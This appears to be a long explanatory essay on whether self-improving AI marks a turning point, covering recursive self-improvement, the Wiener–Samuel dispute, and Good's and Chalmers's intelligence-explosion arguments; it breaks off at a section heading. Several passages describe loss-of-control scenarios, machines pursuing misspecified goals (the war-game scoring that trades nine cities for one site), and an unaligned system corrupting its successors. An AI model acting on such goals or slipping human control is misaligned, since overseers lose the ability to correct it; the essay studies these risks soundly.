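# Expert views on whether self-improving machine learning is a turning point for humanity

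## What a self-improving machine is and what "turning point" can mean

A self-improving machine changes its own program, or the program that produces it, to perform better. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that learning machines may act in ways their makers do not foresee and cannot stop in time, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. These arguments remained largely theoretical until the 2020s, when frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies (those that build the most capable AI systems of their day, such as Anthropic and OpenAI) began using those systems to help build the next ones. Experts disagree about whether this is a turning point for humanity, and the cases below follow their disagreement from Wiener's warning to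 the end of 2026.

Some of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things. "Self-improvement" can describe both a program that adjusts a few numbers and an AI system that might one day design its own replacement. Two experts who both speak of a turning point may be making largely unrelated claims.

### What a machine can change about itself

Most programs never change: the simplest kind of junk-mail filter uses a list of suspicious words that a programmer typed in, and it treats a message the same way on its thousandth day as on its first. A learning filter gives each word a number, or weight, adds up the weights in each message, and files the message as junk if the total passes a limit. When the user moves a message out of the junk folder, the filter lowers the weights of the words in it. The programmer doesn't have to work out in advance which words matter,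 but because nobody wrote the rule the filter ends up with, the programmer has to find out what it will do by testing it or studying the weights. In general, a learning machine is one whose later behaviour depends on rules or numbers it has changed in response to its own results.

A machine can change itself at three levels. It can adjust the weights inside a fixed design, modify the code and tools around a model, or build a whole new model to succeed it.

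A neural network learns by adjusting its weights. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares the network's layers to the floors of a tall building. The input enters at the bottom as numbers, each floor transforms them and passes them up, and the answer comes out at the top. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, trains on text with the last word missing. The training program compares the network's guess with the real word and nudges each weight in the direction that would have improved the guess. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η(∂*L*/∂*w*), where *L* measures how wrong the guess was and η sets the size of the step. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that after many such steps, a second stage called reinforcement learning teaches the model to do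 things like solve science problems and write code.

Throughout this process, the design stays fixed. People choose the number of layers, the measure of error and the rule for changing the weights. For that reason, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, classify the perceptron, a 1958 neural network, and Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as learning systems rather than self-improving ones. The distinction is less clear when a model produces its own training material, for instance by writing practice problems and training on the solutions that pass a check.

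The second thing a machine can change is the code and tools around its model. A language model alone only turns text into more text. Developers make it into an agent, which can pursue a goal over many steps, by adding a scaffold of standing instructions, a memory, tools such as a web browser, and rules for when to stop. Much of this is text and code, which a model can read and write, so the agent can edit its own scaffold. For example, an agent that keeps shipping broken software because it skips the tests can add an instruction to run them, or write a tool that runs them automatically. Ren and colleagues describe such edits, which leave the model's weights unchanged, as faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights, but say that weight changes carry over to more kinds of task. *SIA* (2026) presents a system, also called SIA, that changes both its scaffold and its weights.

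Programs that rework their own methods are older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s. It stored its problem-solving rules of thumb as code that it could modify and test, but it depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. Newer systems also need something to decide which changes count as improvements, whether a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, find that self-training works where a machine can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and gets worse where it cannot.

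Finally, an AI system can design and train a successor. This involves doing AI research, from writing code and running experiments to choosing what to try. The improvement is in the successor, and the original system need not change. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tried a small version of this as an ordinary user (*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, 2026). He asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could, and from that single prompt it built a small one from scratch. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried and evaluated a range of changes, apparently with some success. The small model was far less capable than the system that built it, so the experiment is evidence that AI can carry out the steps, but not that it can build a model better than itself.

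### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is when an AI designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same, without people directing each step. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round comes faster than the last, so that machine ability soon far exceeds human ability. Recursive self-improvement need not lead to an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that it might only multiply the speed of progress, or quickly fizzle out.

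Writers define self-improvement very differently. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes cases where people still do almost all the work. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes and build on them. An agent that edits its own instructions already does this. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously.

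Whether recursive self-improvement is already happening can depend on how the term is defined. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article of June 2026, OpenAI saw "early signs" of it in existing systems. In September the company's head of global affairs wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). These statements can both be true, because the second covers only the fully autonomous form. Conitzer ran into the same problem of definition in October 2026, in a working group meant to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. Its members soon had to ask whether the term still applied if people approved each step, or if they only supplied more hardware.

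*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the point that recursive self-improvement increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at a task. A chess program that gets better at chess, for example, does not get better at building chess programs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that the loop can run through many AI agents, people and computers, and need not be one program rewriting itself, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A rising share of labour done by AI does not by itself show that gains are building on each other in this way.

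### What AI systems do in late 2026

Training adjusts the weights of every large language model, and agents that revise their own scaffolds are in practical use. People and AI systems still build successor models together. AI systems write much of the code and run many of the experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that by August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research work but did none of it with full autonomy. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed standard, with people auditing the outcome. The survey covers only what companies publish, and they may well publish the least about their most advanced work.

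A common measure of what an AI system can do alone is its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose a robot plumber nearly always mends a dripping tap, fits a washbasin in half its attempts, and almost never manages a whole bathroom. If a human plumber needs two hours to fit the washbasin, the robot's time horizon is two hours, however long the robot itself takes. On software tasks, Anthropic's essay gives a time horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The measure is harder to apply to the most capable systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the testing organisation METR, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting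 harder to measure.

Besides being able to complete longer tasks, a self-improving system would need compute, the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI systems. Compute limits how many new ideas an AI company can test, however quickly its staff think of them. Conitzer's experiment produced a small model partly because an ordinary user gets little compute.

The scarcest skill at present seems to be research judgement, the ability to choose which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. In the bakery, the person with this skill knows which of the fifty recipes to try first, and suspects that yesterday's excellent loaf owed more to a fresh delivery of flour than to the recipe. Anthropic's essay describes research judgement as the area where people keep an advantage "for now". Whether more training will supply it is an open question,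 and much of the later dispute depends on the answer.

### Three claims that go by the name of "turning point"

An expert who calls self-improving AI a turning point may mean that progress in AI speeds up permanently, that people lose the power to correct machines, or that AI transforms society as earlier technologies did, at a pace set by people and institutions.

One possible meaning of "turning point" is that research begins to accelerate itself. Suppose a new AI tool makes research 10 percent faster, which helps produce another tool. If good ideas are getting harder to find, the second tool might add only 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Research would level off at a little over 20 percent faster than it began, which would hardly be a turning point for humanity. If each gain is instead larger than the one before, research keeps accelerating until something else runs out. *Recursive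 Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the balance between the returns to research and the growing difficulty of further progress with a reproduction number, much as epidemiologists do for a disease. On its account, progress becomes self-amplifying when the returns outweigh the difficulty, not at a particular level of machine intelligence.

Experts disagree about how that balance will come out. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some participants expected AI to take over more and more of the research until no bottleneck remained. Automation might also go just as far but yield too little to keep progress from leveling off. Others had in mind Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that says the parts of a process that are not sped up limit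 how fast the whole can go. If choosing experiments takes half the time and people do it no faster than before, research can at most double its speed, even if AI does everything else instantly. Or people may keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI cannot yet do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a roughly doubled pace of research at one company, which is compatible with all four possibilities.

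Toner and colleagues doubt that early evidence will settle the matter, because each side can explain away results it did not expect. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, a sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while an enthusiast could blame poor software that someone would soon fix.

Loss of control is a claim about power, and it depends on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people actually want. If a robot cleaner is told to leave no dirt in sight and sweeps it under the rug, that is a small failure of alignment. Lehane notes that such a failure requires neither consciousness nor malice. Normally the maker finds the fault and repairs it, but the worry is that self-improvement could take away the chance to do so. Toner and colleagues expect people to have fewer results they can understand and less time to review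 them, and Ord adds that a single unaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

Keeping a person in charge of approvals may not be enough. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, engineers will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI on the design of a more capable one. This is an argument by analogy, and nobody has run the closed loop that would test it. The argument also applies to slow change, since a company could hand over its research bit by bit for thirty years and then find that it no longer understood enough to take it back.

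The claim about society is compatible with much slower change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. AI may speed up the discovery of a drug, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They see such delays as problems to work on and ask whether drug testing itself could become faster. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, had already classed electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term includes technologies with very large effects. A change on the scale of electricity could reorder daily life without happening in any single year.

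The claims are about different things, so an expert can hold one without the others. Anthropic's essay treats full recursive self-improvement as plausible and fast, but says it expects bottlenecks to still set the pace of life for most people, because more intelligence would not bring elections forward or reveal in a weekend what a drug does over decades. Others expect society to be transformed soon as well. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a "superintelligence perspective" that links three imminent developments: recursive self-improvement, superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task), and then a transformation of society. Each prediction covers both direction and speed, so a critic may accept where AI is heading but reject the timetable.

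In a note of September 2026, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, distinguished between handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement (RSI) and an intelligence explosion. His precedent is software engineering, where AI came to write nearly all the code at many companies without causing an explosion of output or the end of the software engineer. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, and so expects no sudden break even if AI does every task that can be specified. But he also thinks the remaining human bottleneck keeps people in control, and that "full RSI" could remove it. He therefore recommends the closed loop as a target for regulation, ahead of limits on compute.

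## Wiener's warning about learning machines and Samuel's reply (1960)

Others had warned before Norbert Wiener that people might lose control of their machines. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI's risks to society, begins the history with the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and also mentions the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who raised the danger in 1951. Wiener, though, could point to a working machine that had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from such machines, and said so in print four months after Wiener's warning.

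Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. During the Second World War he worked on a theory of prediction meant to make anti-aircraft fire more accurate, and afterwards he refused to do further military research. His early warnings were more about employers and governments than about machines. He wrote *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) partly to warn against "a purely selfish exploitation" of what machines could now do. In a 1949 essay quoted by BeyondTHC, he had predicted that the new machines could make routine factory workers not worth hiring "at any price". He expected "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories went on valuing people as they then did. By 1960 he also worried about machines doing things nobody intended.

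### How Samuel's checkers program learned

Samuel studied machine learning in his spare time. He chose checkers (draughts) because its rules are simple, yet no computer could play it by brute calculation. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (July 1959), Samuel estimated that following every possible line of play would take about 10²¹ centuries, even on a machine that examined three choices every billionth of a second. His program therefore looked only a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached.

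The score was a weighted sum, as in the learning junk-mail filter. Samuel supplied a list of features, such as how many more pieces one side had or how freely it could move, and the program multiplied each by its weight:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …

The program chose moves on the assumption that its opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose the replies to move A lead to scores of 25 and −5, and the replies to move B lead to 10 and 14. The program scores move A as −5 and move B as 10, so it plays move B, even though move A might turn out better.

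If the weights are wrong, the scores will be wrong too. The program had no teacher to give it the true value of a position, so Samuel used the program's own look-ahead. A score that takes several more moves into account should be more reliable than one based only on the current position. When the two differ, the program can treat the look-ahead score as more accurate and adjust its weights to reduce the difference.

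For a small example, take three features: the piece advantage, with a fixed weight of 10, and mobility and control of the centre, each with a weight of 2. The sides have equal numbers of pieces, the machine has three more moves open to it than its opponent has, and it is one square behind in the centre. The score is then

(10 × 0) + (2 × 3) + (2 × −1) = 4.

On its next turn the program looks ahead and finds that the likeliest line of play wins a piece and leaves the other two features even, for a score of 10. The earlier position was apparently better than its score of 4 suggested. Samuel called the gap, here 6, delta. Mobility had counted in favour of the position, so it should get more weight, and the centre had counted against it, so it should get less. If the weights change to 3 and 1, the same position scores

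(10 × 0) + (3 × 3) + (1 × −1) = 8.

The look-ahead score is still 10, because only the piece advantage counts there, and the gap has shrunk from 6 to 2.

The real program set its new weights less directly. It recorded how well the sign of each feature had matched the sign of delta, and gave the largest weights to the features with the strongest record. This method could go wrong when a position improved only because the opponent blundered. After the first tests, Samuel made the program change its weights less when a position turned out better than expected than when it turned out worse.

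The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after each move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for a whole game. In the original version, Beta took over Alpha's weights whenever Alpha won. If Alpha collected three failures, the program treated Alpha as being on the wrong track and set its largest weight to zero. In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its weights fluctuated so much that two features returned to the top of the list with their signs reversed. After Samuel's repairs Alpha won 18 of 28 games, lost four and drew six, though he warned that the two sets of figures were not strictly comparable.

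Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to beat the person who wrote its program. But after 28 games, the version that adjusted its weights had not learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner. In his 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that a much improved program still could not outplay the masters.

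Samuel set the sign of the piece advantage himself, and learning never changed it, so having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. If he had reversed the sign, he noted, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them.

### Wiener's argument

In December 1959 Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago, which he turned into an article for *Science* the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argues that it is false and dangerous to assume, as he said "the man in the street" does, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His argument has three parts.

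Wiener first claimed that a learning machine can surpass its maker. Checkers programs could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training, and people who had played them reported real originality in both their tactics and the way they weighted their strategy. He concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

This goes further than the evidence. Samuel could not predict the weights his program would learn, but he kept nearly all control over it. He could stop it, restore earlier settings by hand or rewrite it, and it could only play checkers.

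Wiener linked the two through speed. He granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but they may do so only after it has finished its task, when their criticism is useless. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before stopping. Samuel's figures illustrate the difference in speed. His computer needed 7.5 milliseconds to score a position using sixteen features and took about thirty seconds over a move, enough time to score at most 4,000 positions. A person who spent ten seconds checking each of those would need about eleven hours to review one move.

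Wiener illustrated his warning with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away and cannot make it stop. The boy nearly drowns before the master returns. Wiener added that even if the spell to stop the broom had been in the master's library, the boy might have drowned before he found it. People therefore need to know in time that a machine needs stopping, as well as have a means of stopping it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients with sound muscles fall over because they cannot sense the position of their own bodies.

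Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible. The owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Six months is enough time to think, so the machine's speed cannot be the whole problem. The owner found out too late, and the factory had the wrong goal from the start.

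The third part of Wiener's argument is that a machine pursues the purpose it has, which may differ from the one its makers meant. He took the idea from stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a consolation payment after machinery kills his son at work.

Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to "push the button". Samuel's program could learn from thousands of moves, but a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and someone would have to write the rules for winning. If the rules gave ten points for each enemy missile site destroyed and took away one for each city lost at home, the machine would give up nine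 cities to destroy one site, because that would put it a point ahead. Wiener feared that a machine would win on points in this way while sacrificing "national survival".

Wiener's general statement of the problem has lasted longer than his examples. He wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

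Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and many clever Greek slaves must have dominated duller Roman masters. He thought that as machines improved, the catastrophe Butler had imagined, in which machines rule over people, came "nearer and nearer". Still, he expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, although that level might keep rising. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reads the article as announcing that Butler's fiction had already become reality, which is a stronger claim than Wiener made.

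He saw no foreseeable limit to the number of levels of learning that engineers could build in, from a machine that adjusts its policy to one that also adjusts how it makes those adjustments. But the article does not discuss machines that design better machines, which became the basis of I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion five years later.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, "Wiener, to the contrary", nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction (Freethink, *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*).

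Samuel also explained why a machine can seem to have intentions. These are either its programmer's intentions, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer has also specified. He argued that a machine cannot do anything until someone has instructed it how to proceed, and that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

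A 1960 newspaper headline, reproduced by Freethink, reported IBM's experts as saying that electronic brains were no threat to man's world. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) still called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and described it as an attempt to hand over problems that people ought to be able to delegate to machines.

Samuel has the stronger argument about whether machines have a will. His program had no wishes of its own, which greatly weakens the comparison with a slave, since a slave outwits a master in order to get something. The same goes for Butler's ruling machines. But most of Wiener's argument does not depend on machines having a will, because no intent to harm is involved when the broom in the fable endangers the apprentice or the bottle factory bankrupts its owner.

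Samuel's claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in is harder to judge, because it can mean either that the output follows entirely from the instructions or that the programmer already knows what the output will be. If someone programs a computer to find the ten-thousandth prime number, the answer follows from the instructions even though the programmer doesn't know it. Samuel's claim is true in the first sense, but Wiener needed only to deny the second, and Samuel's own paper supports Wiener on this point. Samuel had left the correct weights "unknown and unspecified", the program found a set that could beat him, and its early instability surprised him and had to be repaired.

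Others soon made the same point. A passage in a 1977 anthology from the magazine Creative Computing calls it wrong to conclude that a computer can be no more intelligent than its programmer, or that the programmer can accurately predict what it will do.

Samuel could fairly have answered that his program was not very original, since it chose among 38 features he had supplied and he had found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own. Wiener overstated the program's originality, if originality means coming up with new ideas about checkers. But a machine can still be dangerous when it combines old ideas in a way people did not expect.

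Samuel's argument does not address the problem of speed. A machine can act too fast for its supervisors to keep up, whether or not it has a will. If every result follows from the program, someone with enough time could work out in advance what the machine will do. Wiener had already granted this, but he objected that people would not have the time.

Samuel's account of machine purpose comes close to supporting Wiener's argument. If a machine's intentions are those of its programmer "as specified in advance", then it will follow the specification even where the programmer made a mistake. With one sign reversed, the checkers program would have run correctly but learned to lose its pieces. The subsidiary intentions make the problem harder, because the machine may derive aims from the rules that the programmer never thought of.

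This looked manageable to Samuel and alarming to Wiener partly because a mistake would show up much sooner in Samuel's example than in Wiener's. A reversed sign in a checkers program shows up in the first few games, and the programmer corrects it and starts again, having wasted some computer time. In Wiener's war example, the first real test of the machine's purpose is the war itself. Most things people might want a machine to do fall between these cases, and the danger of each depends on how soon someone would notice a wrong purpose and whether anyone could still undo the damage. Neither man explained how to tell in advance which kind of case one was dealing with.

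### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener continued to use Samuel's checkers program as an example after Samuel's reply. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, he cites it as a machine that learns, "or at least appears to learn". He asks whether a creator can play a serious game against his own creature, as God does against the Devil in the Book of Job. A programmer who loses at checkers to his own program shows that such a game can be a real contest, even though one might expect the creator always to win.

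In the book, Wiener also defines a learning system as one that adjusts how it turns inputs into outputs to do better by some criterion of performance. In a game, the criterion is winning, and the rules define what counts as a win. Outside games, someone has to choose the criterion, so any learning machine may be given a bad one.

This is now one of the central problems of AI alignment, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell based his own account of it on Wiener's sentence about purpose. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, traces the idea to Wiener's article and says that essentially no research followed for decades, because making AI more capable seemed more urgent.

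*Safety without alignment* (2023) quotes Wiener's sentence and questions whether putting in the right purpose is the right goal. It argues that people need a guarantee of safety, based on something that grows stronger as the machine develops, such as its ability to reason logically. Wiener's remark about slaves gives the objection some support, because if intelligence and obedience conflict, a purpose that controls a simple machine may not control a more intelligent one. But a machine that reasons better will not necessarily arrive at what people want. For example, a perfectly logical war machine could still sacrifice the nine cities.

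### "Intellectual laziness", and what Wiener hoped for

In February 1964, the year he died, Wiener gave U.S. News & World Report an interview titled *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, but that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". He said some people were so fascinated by gadgets, or so unwilling to make decisions, that they would let the machine settle how it should be used. If machines ever learned more than people, he said, it would be because people had stopped learning, and if people turned out not to be smarter than the machine, that would be suicide rather than assassination.

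This sounds much closer to Samuel's view. Both men now blamed people, and neither thought the machine had a will. They still differed on how much trouble they expected people to cause. Wiener guessed that people used computers intelligently in only about a tenth of cases, since it takes intelligence to know what to give the machine. He thought it "top-level foolishness" to program war games by artificial standards of success, and was sure that some people were already considering learning machines for the decision to launch. He thought they needed a system that would work out what happens if someone pushes the button in many different circumstances, and above all when not to push it.

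That suggestion is typical of what he wanted from automation. He was glad to let computers do the calculation but opposed letting them make the decision. He thought they should extend human powers. They were already better than people at bookkeeping and selling tickets, and they could help a person with ideas cover more ground in the same time. People remained much better at handling material that had not yet "jelled", and he saw no economic sense in making computers do such work.

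Wiener expected machines to take many more jobs, and the trend was already visible. Hong reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Wiener said that society could no longer value people by their jobs and would have to value them as people. He said "we're sunk" without such a change, but gave no plan for achieving it.

He also thought that people could not unlearn what they knew about computers but could decide not to use them in particular cases. He pointed out that societies had held back advances before, and that having a new weapon does not oblige anyone to use it at once. In 1960 he had already rejected the "naive assumption" that the faster people put new powers to use, the better.

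Samuel returned to the dispute in March 1981, long after Wiener's death, when he sent P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, comments on a paper Wiener had written in 1952. Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed. In it Wiener hoped that the machine age might bring a great flourishing of "human prosperity and culture", provided that people kept their primacy over their means of production. He also wrote that machines threatened humanity only as an embodiment of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which Samuel thought was still true. Samuel complained that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that Wiener's followers did science a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

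Samuel thought events had proved him right, because the computer had done a great deal of good and Wiener's fears had turned out "largely unjustified". But by his own account, computers up to 1981 had mainly been used to store and process information. Two decades of mostly trouble-free use for that purpose gave little evidence about the machines Wiener had warned of, which learn, act faster than people can follow, and do things nobody can undo.

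## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion (1965) and its critics

Samuel's checkers program improved only at its task, but I. J. Good considered a machine that also gets better at designing machines. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the war, gave an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, in June 1959, eleven months before Wiener's article appeared. In a passage that Pablo Stafforini reproduces on his website, Good predicted that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

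### The argument and its condition

The full version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), whose reference list includes two of Samuel's papers and nothing by Wiener. It can be set out like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
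3. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Conclusion: the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat points out that people who quote the argument often leave out the fourth premise. Good expected the machine to tell its designers how to control it, and did not assume they would already know. But its advice is useful only if it is already cooperative, so people would need some control over it before they could ask. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge objects that such a machine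 would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". Still, his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. In a short autobiography from 1998, which Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

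He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way", according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was wrong about the date, but this doesn't affect his argument, which only concerns what happens once such a machine exists. The argument's weak point is its third premise, for which Good offered little support beyond a guess that if a machine of ordinary human intelligence could be built, one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

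### The premise Good left unstated

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His version runs:

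1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Conclusion: there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line carries the proviso "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to build the next machine could be a defeater. Chalmers set loose time limits, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

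The third premise of Good's argument is the explosion itself. If people build a machine that is a better designer than they are, it can design a better machine than any that people can design, including the first machine. The same reasoning applies to its successor. But ability could level off even if every machine is better than its maker, as research speed does when each gain is half the one before.

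Ruling this out requires an assumption that Chalmers makes explicit and calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first machine is δ times as intelligent as a person, the second is at least δ times as intelligent as the first, and the *n*th is at least δⁿ times as intelligent as a person. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10 percent per generation, the 49th machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as a person.

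Whether the thesis is true may depend on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so the scale has to fit what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. He also shows that the argument does not require general intelligence. It requires one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link from that ability to others that people care about, though this link may be weak. Reed (2026) raises a doubt of this kind in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

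Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the machines themselves. He answered that small differences between people already make large differences to what they design. Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is thin evidence, since Turing worked at the very start of a field, when its largest discoveries had not yet been made. Chalmers thought people or machines choosing not to proceed was more likely to prevent an explosion than any technical limit. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

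### Returns on reinvested thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restates the problem as one of investment. An AI system can use its thinking to make itself, or a successor, better at thinking. The return on cognitive reinvestment, as Yudkowsky calls it, is how much extra thinking this produces. He illustrates it with a nuclear reactor, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

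In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on the delay between rounds as well as on *k*. An AI system that has to wait for a new chip factory before it can improve faces a delay that a system rewriting its own software does not.

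One of the three possibilities Yudkowsky sketches is an "intelligence fizzle", in which *k* is below 1 because each further gain takes exponentially more effort. Suppose the gain is the base-10 logarithm of the work put in. A thousand units of work then yield a gain of 3, and reinvesting those 3 units raises the next gain only to log(1,003), or about 3.001.

In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI raises the growth rate gradually. In the "intelligence explosion" scenario, *k* is well above 1 and the delays are short. The system rewrites its software and buys or steals more hardware, and by the time the easy gains run out, it is intelligent enough to invent new technology.

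Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion rests partly on evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better minds did not become drastically harder to find. Humans then gained a great deal from agriculture, science and computers, but they could not use those gains to give themselves larger or faster brains, whereas an AI system could. Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it has another weakness. Evolution does not become more intelligent as it goes, so its record is evidence about how hard improvements are to find, but much weaker evidence about whether a system that does become more intelligent would find them fast enough to keep accelerating. Yudkowsky presented the size of *k* as an open problem, and the economic models of 2025 and 2026 are attempts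 to estimate something close to it.

### Whether a mind can outgrow its surroundings

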